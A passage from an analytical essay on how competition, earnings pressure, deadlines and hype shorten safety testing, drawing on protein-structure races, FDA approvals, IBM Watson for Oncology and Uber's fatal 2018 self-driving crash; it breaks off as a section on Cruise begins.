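Let u = exp(−kT) be the share of faults left after testing for time T. Further testing improves the product at the rate ku, while the risk of losing everything reduces the expected payoff at the rate h(1 − u). The developer should stop when these two rates are equal, which happens when u = h/(h + k). Solving for T gives a testing time of ln(1 + k/h)/k.

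When h is 0.1, the developer tests for 3.6 months and leaves 17 per cent of the faults. When h is 0.5, it tests for 1.4 months and leaves 50 per cent. Rivals' rates add together, so if each rival has a rate of 0.1, h is 0.1 with one rival and 0.5 with five. A developer with one rival would cut testing by the same amount if it believed that rival was five times as fast.

As in the AI race, the size of the prize does not affect the amount of testing if the number and speed of rivals stay the same. A product worth a billion dollars gets the same amount of testing as one worth a million. In practice, a billion-dollar market would attract more rivals.

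The result depends on what the runner-up gets. If a developer that launches second keeps a quarter of the product's value, with h at 0.5 it tests for 2.2 months instead of 1.4 and leaves 33 per cent of the faults. Persuading that developer that second place is worthless would cut its testing by about three and a half weeks.

The basic example also leaves out liability. Suppose faults bring lawsuits as well as lost sales, and a product launched with all its faults would lose the developer as much as a faultless one earns. The value at launch becomes 1 − 2u, and the best u is half what it was. At h = 0.5 the developer now tests for 2.8 months and leaves 25 per cent of the faults. Concern for the company's reputation would have much the same effect, as long as customers could tell whose product had failed.

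The example also leaves out repairs after release. Developers can often fix software once it is in use, which makes an early launch less harmful, though not for anyone the fault has already injured. The example also holds the rivals' speed fixed. If developers respond to one another by testing less, h rises for all of them and each cuts testing further. Finally, the developer in the example cares about faults only as far as they reduce its own earnings, so its choice may not be the right one for the public.

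### The race to publish protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests a model of timing similar to the example above, using data on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In the model, a scientist who works longer produces better work but risks losing credit to a competitor. The model also includes an earlier stage in which scientists decide how much to invest in starting a project. Promising projects attract more investment and so more competitors, and the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

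To find a protein's shape, a biologist usually grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals give sharper data, and more time spent adjusting the model improves the fit, so the biologist has to judge when the result is good enough. Journals require biologists to deposit the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

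The study is possible because the archive scores every structure by the same standards. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index. The first is resolution, the fineness of detail in the X-ray data. The second measures how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the biologist set aside while building it. The third counts places where the protein chain bends at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks the scores itself, so a team cannot raise them by promoting its work.

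Hill and Stein also needed to know how important each project looked before anyone started it. They predicted how often scientists would cite the resulting paper in its first three years from facts a biologist would already have known, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers others had written about it. They call this prediction the project's potential. It explains only about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank, but their sample of 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive, is large enough that a rough measure can still reveal a pattern.

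The main comparison is between projects at the 90th percentile of potential and those at the 10th. Leaving out a group of publicly funded consortia, they found:

- The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited a near-identical structure when the first team's became public. The rate for low-potential projects was about 6 per cent.
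- Biologists took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure, out of a typical 1.8 years.
- Quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure is worse than roughly three quarters of the low-potential ones.

The time figure is the least reliable of these because it starts when the biologist collects the X-ray data. It leaves out the months spent growing crystals, when much of the corner-cutting could happen.

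### Hurry or difficulty?

Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein first adjusted for the size of each structure, which strongly predicts quality. The effect of potential shrank by only about a tenth. They then compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists tend to choose important proteins. The difference in quality shrank somewhat but remained, and the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

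Structural-genomics consortia provide a better check. Governments paid these groups to fill gaps in the set of known protein structures, and they published papers on only about a fifth of the structures they solved, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists. They therefore had much less reason to care about being first. If quality fell for important proteins only because those proteins were harder to work on, it should have fallen just as steeply for these groups.

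The consortia's work was about as good as other scientists' at low potential, but its quality fell less steeply as potential rose. Subtracting the consortia's pattern from everyone else's leaves an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations in quality and just over four months in time. Hill and Stein prefer this estimate and consider it conservative, because the consortia may have felt some competition too.

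The consortia are an imperfect comparison because they chose smaller proteins on average, and their proteins could differ from other scientists' in ways that the size measures miss. They also deposited structures about a year sooner after collecting data than other scientists did, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper. Their speed was not a sign of carelessness, so a quick release alone does not show that a company was careless.

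The evidence is weaker for recorded races, where structures were only slightly worse than the rest and the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein answer that scientists react to the risk of a competitor, whether or not one later appears, so recorded races are a poor measure of the pressure they felt. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with those of other organisms. The structures of human proteins were completed about two months faster and were 0.2 standard deviations worse in quality. Their explanation for the recorded races is reasonable, but the case then rests on indirect measures of competition, and the protein comparison also assumes that human proteins differ in no other way that affects quality.

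Hill and Stein therefore also ran an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing and others that this was very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival thought the project would take 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but their score for checking was only 3.4 per cent lower. They may have planned to finish sooner by working longer hours or putting other projects aside, or they may have been reluctant to admit what they would skip.

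The same questions went to scientists in fields from ecology to optics, and more than 8,000 replied in all. Competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, so those who worry about being scooped may be overrepresented.

### What the rushed structures cost

A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires a more precise one. About 35 per cent of the structures from scientists outside the consortia fail a proposed standard for resolution. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure fails that standard.

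Hill and Stein estimate that other teams' improved versions later closed three quarters of the gap between the first structures and those the consortia would have produced. But a later team usually has to grow a new crystal and start over, which typically costs $120,000. The total cost since the archive opened in 1971 is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the cost of each structure is assumed to be less certain.

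Hill and Stein accept that quick, rough work does little harm where the next person can easily build on it, which is relevant to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. A naturalist who publishes a survey of 350 bird species can add another 350 later without redoing the first half. A crystallographer would have to redo the earlier work, as would a researcher who gave patients the wrong dose in a clinical trial. Software is often closer to the bird survey, although a hospital that has reorganised its work around a faulty program may find the fault hard to correct.

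In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the same researchers found that teams who lost a race received only 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners. Biologists still seem to have hurried although second place was worth a good deal, so competition can reduce quality even in a market that is not winner-takes-all.

### Earnings forecasts and injured workers

Protein research shows competition lowering quality, but a low-quality protein structure doesn't injure anyone. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines workplace safety, where lapses can hurt people, and the pressure comes from investors instead of rivals. Stock analysts forecast what a company will earn, and managers dislike falling short. A company that exactly meets or barely beats its forecast is more likely than most to have strained to do so.

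The researchers combined injury records from the US workplace safety regulator with company accounts. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a repost of the researchers' own article, reports a sample of 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 firms. Rates of injury and illness were 5 to 15 per cent higher when a firm met or just beat its forecast. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports, from data covering 2002 to 2011, that about one worker in 24 was injured at such firms, compared with one in 27 at others.

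Injury rates were high at firms that barely met their earnings forecasts, but not at firms that comfortably beat them. If busy years had produced both the good earnings and the accidents, without anybody neglecting safety, both groups should have had high rates. At the firms that barely met their forecasts, injuries went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes safety training and oversight. The accounts do not show which safety measures managers cut, so the researchers have to infer that safety was neglected.

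Attention from investors can be good for workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may discourage firms from neglecting safety in general, yet encourage it in a quarter when a firm is a cent short of its target. If the same is true of AI companies, publicity could make them more careful in general but less careful just before a promised launch.

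### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Governments can also set deadlines. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency had to review most new drugs within a fixed time. The deadline was six months for urgent drugs and twelve months, later ten, for others. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose funding for its staff.

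*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before these deadlines, a pattern that did not exist before the deadlines were introduced. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

The researchers then followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Dosage forms of these drugs also left the market more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

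Drugs approved just before the deadline may have been harder cases, which would have been riskier however long the agency had. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease each drug treats, how novel the drug was and whether it was urgent. They also compared the drugs with others that had spent the same time under review before deadlines existed, and report that this comparison supported their conclusion.

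In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the analysis contains clear data errors and omits obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Carpenter had already revised an earlier version of the research in 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings and said that the FDA had missed many too. Fierce Healthcare's *Spotlight revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reported that, in the revision, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others.

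Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably. The evidence that approvals bunch together looks solid. The harm is plausible but unsettled, and a full assessment would also have to count the patients who benefited from getting good drugs sooner.

### Inflated and accurate expectations

None of the three studies separates inflated expectations from accurate ones. Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting the citations its paper actually received, so the projects that biologists rushed were, on average, about as important as they looked. When a firm barely meets an earnings forecast, the forecast may have been accurate, or it may have been too high until managers put pressure on their workers to meet it. The FDA's deadlines came from a political bargain about waiting times and applied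 to drugs whether or not anyone had overpraised them.

To separate the effect of hype from that of actual value, researchers would need to compare projects that turned out to be equally valuable, some of which people had overrated beforehand. If teams took less care with the overrated ones, hype would be the likely reason. AI products would be difficult to study this way because no archive scores them all by the same standards.

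Hill and Stein's experiment comes nearest to isolating the effect of beliefs, since the projects were imaginary. Telling biologists that a rival existed changed their plans. In a separate question, the researchers varied how promising the project was. Biologists who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a competitor at 72 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for those who expected a middling journal. So exaggerating a project's promise would probably make scientists expect more rivals, and expecting rivals makes them plan to finish sooner.

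But the combined effect may be small. The biologists who planned to finish six months earlier were responding to a rise in the chance of competition from below 10 per cent to above 90 per cent. A rise of 15 percentage points is less than a fifth as large. If their responses are proportional, it would shorten a project by about a month and reduce planned checks by less than 1 per cent. Hype large enough to bring in several real competitors could have a much larger effect.

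## IBM Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was a program that ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM began selling it around 2014 and reported 230 hospitals as users by 2018, although the company had never shown that patients did better when their doctors consulted it. This case is mainly about hospitals that believed IBM's promises. IBM had little reason to worry about being second, unlike the biologists who hurried to publish protein structures.

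### From a quiz show to cancer care

In 2011 Watson, an IBM computer that could answer questions in ordinary English, beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM wanted to rely less on selling hardware and chose medicine as one of its main markets for AI. Winning the quiz was weak evidence that Watson would succeed in medicine. A *Jeopardy!* question has one right answer, which the programme's writers know in advance, whereas oncologists often disagree about the best treatment and may wait years to learn who was right.

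In 2012 IBM made agreements with two cancer centres. Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York helped train the product that became Watson for Oncology, and MD Anderson in Houston began a separate project to build its own advisory system. The table below compares four public claims with the state of the work at the time. The first two come from press releases, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work* and one by MD Anderson (2013), and the third comes from an IBM blog post, *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*. John Kelly, a senior vice president at IBM, made the fourth, which the medical news site STAT reported in an article listed in the AI Incident Database as *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

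| Date | Public claim | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Watson can sift 1.5 million patient records and offer treatment options in seconds | Training had started with 1,500 lung cancer cases, and the first two medical practices were about to begin testing |
| October 2013 | MD Anderson "is using" Watson for "its mission to eradicate cancer" | A prototype, aimed first at leukaemia |
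| Mid-2017 | Watson "agrees" with expert doctors "in the vast majority of cases" | Studies of agreement, but none of the effect on patients |
| About May 2018 | Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data" | As of July 2017, between 106 and 635 training cases for each of eight cancers, all of them invented |

Press coverage could be just as generous. In February 2013, Fitzgerald wrote in *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially* that Watson was "graduating from its medical residency", although neither practice had tried it yet. Both 2013 press releases at least described most of the benefits as "expected". The 2018 claim is harder to excuse because managers in IBM's Watson Health division had seen the real numbers a year earlier, though STAT does not show that Kelly had.

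### How Watson learned to rank treatments

A nurse entered a patient's details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The program listed possible treatments in green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended), along with relevant medical articles. STAT's first investigation, published in 2017 and republished by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the ranking came entirely from training by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Many users assumed that it came from the articles.

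STAT's reporters watched a training session at which three oncologists and five IBM engineers discussed patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon among them said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and there was little evidence for the alternatives. The doctors still had to give each treatment a colour rating. Watson learned only from which treatment these doctors preferred, not from how long patients lived after a treatment.

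Watson searched for articles separately from generating its advice, so the articles sometimes failed to support the advice. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The study it cited covered patients whose cancer had spread there.

Watson had much in common with the expert systems of the 1980s, including the difficulty of keeping them up to date. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference talk, but that Watson could not change as quickly because its trainers had to supply new literature and cases.

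The internal slides that STAT obtained in 2018 described the training cases as "synthetic", meaning doctors and engineers had made up the patients. One or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, and IBM had chosen the number of cases "without statistical input". Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so the 106 cases for ovarian cancer could have covered at most about a tenth of them. Many combinations are rare or make no difference to treatment, but a statistician could have worked out which ones the cases needed to include.

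Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had first used real patients' records, and that IBM had then decided invented cases were better because old records reflect outdated treatments. This is a reasonable argument for a program meant to pass on current expert opinion. But invented patients have no real outcomes, so their cases could not be used to check whether the experts were right.

### The MD Anderson project

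MD Anderson's adviser never went into clinical use. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that a University of Texas audit put the spending at $62.1 million and found that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules. According to the trade magazine CIO, almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC. The hospital and IBM extended their contract 12 times. The project expanded from one group of blood disorders to several leukaemias and then lung cancer. In 2016, the hospital adopted a new medical records system that Watson could not read.

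The auditors examined only contracts and purchasing, and warned readers not to treat their report as an opinion on how well the system worked. An IBM executive made the same point to BioWorld. But the audit recorded that IBM and the university had agreed the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and had prohibited its use in treating patients.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records was much harder than anyone had expected, and that her team had struggled to work out how to test whether a digital adviser was safe. MD Anderson had strong reasons to hurry, because it had announced a mission to eradicate cancer and spent tens of millions of dollars on it. It still kept the unfinished system away from patients, which counts against the idea that hype reliably leads to rushed deployment.

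### Agreement with local doctors

IBM's main evidence for Watson for Oncology came from concordance studies, which measure how often the program's advice matches what doctors chose for the same patients. In December 2016 OncLive reported 90 per cent agreement for 638 breast cancer patients at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. An IBM blog post listed 96 per cent for lung cancer at the same hospital, 83 per cent overall at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, and 49 per cent for certain stomach cancers at a hospital in South Korea. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91 per cent agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai. At Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, agreement was about 33 per cent.

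The Danish test covered 31 cases, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Doctors in Copenhagen thought the program relied too much on American studies. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. These scores therefore partly measure how closely a hospital's practice resembles practice in New York.

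Watson's rate of agreement with doctors depends on what counts as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies, none of them randomised. Agreement was 81.5 per cent when the doctors' choice could be a treatment Watson marked either green (recommended) or orange (for consideration), but 52.7 per cent when only green counted.

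Even perfect agreement with doctors would not show that Watson benefits patients. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 out of 100 patients. If Watson makes the same choices, agreement is 100 per cent but no patient is better off. If Watson chooses the best treatment for all 100, agreement falls to 80 per cent, but 20 patients could get better treatment. Agreement is also 80 per cent if Watson differs only on 20 patients whom the doctors were treating correctly, and following its advice would make those 20 worse off.

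Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, used a better method. A panel of oncologists at Bumrungrad assessed pairs of treatments, one from Watson and one from the patient's own doctor, without knowing which was which. The two treatments were identical in 166 of 313 comparisons. In the 147 that differed, the panel rejected Watson's choice alone 47 times, the doctor's alone 19 times and both 28 times.

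The panel found Watson's advice unacceptable in 24 per cent of the 313 comparisons and the doctors' choices in 15 per cent. "Unacceptable" meant contrary to the hospital's own practice, a standard that probably favoured its doctors. But IBM paid for the study and several of its employees were among the researchers, so the result is unlikely to be biased against Watson. The researchers concluded that the program should support doctors rather than replace them, and that studies of patients' long-term health were still needed.

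### The missing trial

The missing safety step was a trial comparing patients whose doctors consulted Watson with similar patients whose doctors did not. Such a trial would have been difficult. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which the program changed about 5 per cent of treatment decisions for complex breast cancers. If every change saved a life, survival might rise from, say, 60 to 65 per cent, and a trial would need about 2,900 patients for a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. If survival rose by one percentage point, the trial would need about 75,000 patients.

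IBM told Gizmodo in 2018 that Watson for Oncology had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, so it could easily have enrolled enough patients for the smaller trial. That trial would probably have missed a modest benefit but could have detected a large one, or serious harm. A cheaper study could have randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the program and had independent oncologists judge their decisions.

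Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, publicly dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a trial before selling the product, asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor, because people who jump from a plane without a parachute nearly always die, while oncologists already help many patients without Watson.

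Norden was less confident in private. In a presentation dated 26 June 2017, he wrote that the agreement studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He expected sophisticated customers to demand stronger evidence, but called a rigorous study "a very high-risk endeavor" that could embarrass IBM or damage its business. His job title appears on the blog post promoting the agreement studies, which was written at about the same time.

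IBM does not seem to have needed a trial before selling Watson for Oncology to hospitals. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher who has written a book on AI in health care, told STAT that neither South Korean nor US regulators required one. Choi is not a regulator, but his account fits the fact that IBM sold the system without a trial. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, thought that companies should have to prove such systems safe and effective before selling them.

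Whether this was a rushed deployment depends on why IBM skipped the trial. STAT concluded that IBM had released the product in a "rush to bolster flagging revenue", which had fallen for 21 quarters in a row by 2017. That motive would fit the definition, and it resembles the earnings pressure associated with more injuries in other industries. But Norden's objection to a trial in 2017 was that the results might be bad, and more time would not have removed that objection. No published document shows why IBM decided to start selling without a trial.

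### Unsafe advice and the question of harm

The slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns doctors not to give it to such patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was part of IBM's testing and that no real patient had received the recommendation.

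STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents. This is only mildly reassuring, since nobody was systematically comparing patient outcomes with and without Watson. In most hospitals, an oncologist would probably have caught a mistake as obvious as the bevacizumab one. But UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 per cent of the time.

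Watson could have done the most good at this hospital, because the alternative was a generalist with little cancer training, but doctors there were also the least likely to object to a bad recommendation. The manager who praised the program to STAT worked for a company that owned most of the hospital. He may have been right, but only a record of patients' outcomes could have confirmed it.

In response to the 2018 article, IBM said it had learned from customers' feedback and released 11 updates in a year, adding national guidelines for several cancers. The updates may well have fixed some of the faults described in the slides, but they were not evidence of whether patients benefited from the advice. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

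### Why hospitals bought it

Neither of STAT's investigations describes a rival product that IBM was trying to beat to market with Watson for Oncology. By 2017 IBM had many competitors in medical AI, including Google and Amazon, and one financial firm thought IBM was falling behind them, but IBM had already been selling Watson for Oncology for three years.

Buyers' beliefs matter much more to the case. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products. The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the program thought it held information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the product was useless for most cases and that the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision.

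After STAT's second article, the consultancy Advisory Board advised hospitals to make AI vendors prove their products on the hospital's own data before committing to buy (*IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, 2018). The Danish hospital Rigshospitalet had done roughly that, and decided against Watson after testing it on 31 cases. Even with more modest marketing, IBM might well have skipped a trial, because its revenue was falling and no law required one. But more hospitals might have tested the program as Rigshospitalet did, and fewer would have bought it.

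## Self-driving cars at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Companies building self-driving cars were racing one another, whereas IBM had no rival about to beat its cancer program to market. The car companies also tested on public roads, where a missing precaution could kill a bystander, while IBM's program usually reached patients only through a doctor. Uber, Cruise and Waymo worked on the same problem and attracted similar expectations. An Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged another woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, although California had just barred its driverless cars from freeways.

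### Promises with dates

Ford, Lyft, General Motors (GM) and Tesla all made predictions about self-driving cars that proved wrong. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car with no steering wheel in ride-hailing services in 2021. A month later Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. GM told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in big cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

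Uber had an internal goal of offering a driverless service by the end of 2018, according to Autofile (2018), which drew on a New York Times investigation. Matousek reports in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* that the company had also mentioned a date of mid-2019.

Ford committed $1 billion to the self-driving start-up Argo AI in 2017, and in 2018 SoftBank and Honda promised Cruise about $5 billion between them. In April 2019, a year after the fatal Uber crash, Toyota, Denso and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit.

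The predicted dates were hype, even though the technology eventually worked. In California in 2017, Waymo's test cars drove about 5,600 miles for each time a human had to take over. GM's drove about 1,200, roughly what an average American drives in a month. These results were impressive for a research project, but they did not support a forecast of driverless taxis within two years.

There was also a moral case for self-driving cars. CityLab (2018) described the hope that they would prevent tens of thousands of deaths a year, and interviewed a former Uber backup driver who had been eager to take part. That hope can make longer testing look irresponsible, but delay leads to avoidable deaths only if the cars are already safer than human drivers, and a company can't know whether they are without testing them.

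### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software approached at about 44 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

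| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to be |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
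| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not predict that she would keep walking. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted a moment longer, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as a car or cyclist would. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians doing this, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

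The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a full second while the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently before hitting Herzberg at 39 mph.

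Removing the pause alone would have helped only somewhat, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under that limit, the car would still have been doing 30 to 35 mph at impact. A rough calculation from the Board's figures suggests that braking at the software's maximum force for the whole 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the Board that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.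 However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene with a dummy and the same model of car, and the car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on whether its own system or Volvo's would take priority. It was testing on public roads again within nine months, with Volvo's braking switched on. Engineers could therefore solve the conflict between the two systems if their managers gave them the time.

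### One operator instead of two

The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The Board also blamed Uber for relying so heavily on her. People are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works, and they get worse as its failures become rarer, a problem called automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times. Uber filmed her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. In the previous year, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

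Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the Board that this let it run more test cars. A spokesperson told Matousek that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not for safety. The Board was not persuaded, because a second person can spot hazards and their presence reminds the driver to do the job properly. A lone operator also has to look away from the road to use the tablet.

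This change comes closer to the definition of a rushed deployment than anything in the earlier cases. According to Matousek, some employees had told managers that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert. Uber gained speed, as its test cars had covered one million miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the time of the crash. A second employee in the car might not have saved Herzberg, but an operator would probably have been much less willing to watch television next to a colleague.

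Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn them about safety. According to Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, Miller complained that cars were being damaged nearly every other day. The Board counted only 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Its count covered only cars driving themselves, so Miller may also have been counting damage under manual driving.

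### The chief executive's ride

The Board's findings do not mention a deadline. That part of the story comes from journalists.

Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, considered closing the self-driving unit, which was losing money. ABC15, citing the New York Times, reported that a briefing in Pittsburgh persuaded him and other executives to keep going. He planned a test ride for April 2018, which the Arizona team saw as a critical chance to show progress, according to Boing Boing (2018). The team wanted to complete the ride without human intervention, but it was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions, slightly more than one lap of the 11.2-mile route in Tempe.

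Most of these accounts repeat the same New York Times investigation, so they amount to one source. Business Insider did its own reporting. Its article *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, by Matousek and Bort, cited employees and documents for the claim that the unit had turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi on what staff called "Dara's ride". The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that a car that brakes for every doubtful object gives an unpleasant ride, and that the easiest way to make the ride smoother is to brake for fewer things.

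Uber told the Board that it had suppressed braking because of false alarms. This fits Business Insider's account, since false alarms would also have spoiled the demonstration. But a team with no demonstration to prepare might well have built in the same pause, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. The evidence that the demonstration ride influenced the decision is suggestive, but it depends on anonymous employees and on documents that Business Insider did not publish with the claim.

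Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, thought instead that Uber had removed the second operator because it grew complacent when the car performed as well as expected or better. That is hard to reconcile with cars that could barely drive 13 miles without help. The removal fits better with Matousek's report that Uber had been trying to launch a ride service "as quickly as possible".

The pressure came partly from competition. Daisuke Wakabayashi, who wrote the New York Times story, told Cheddar that Uber was years behind Waymo and "racing to catch up". There was also pressure inside the company, because the unit's survival depended on impressing one man. Hype contributed by making it seem reasonable to plan a driverless service for 2018 or 2019 around a car that needed help every 13 miles.

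### Cruise and the woman under the car

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 80 per cent of it. In 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and in 2023 it still aimed for $1 billion in 2025. Cruise had charged for driverless rides in San Francisco only since June 2022, and would need many more cars and cities to reach the 2025 target. By autumn 2023 Cruise was running or preparing services in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami. It had also bought full-page newspaper advertisements that began "Humans are terrible drivers."

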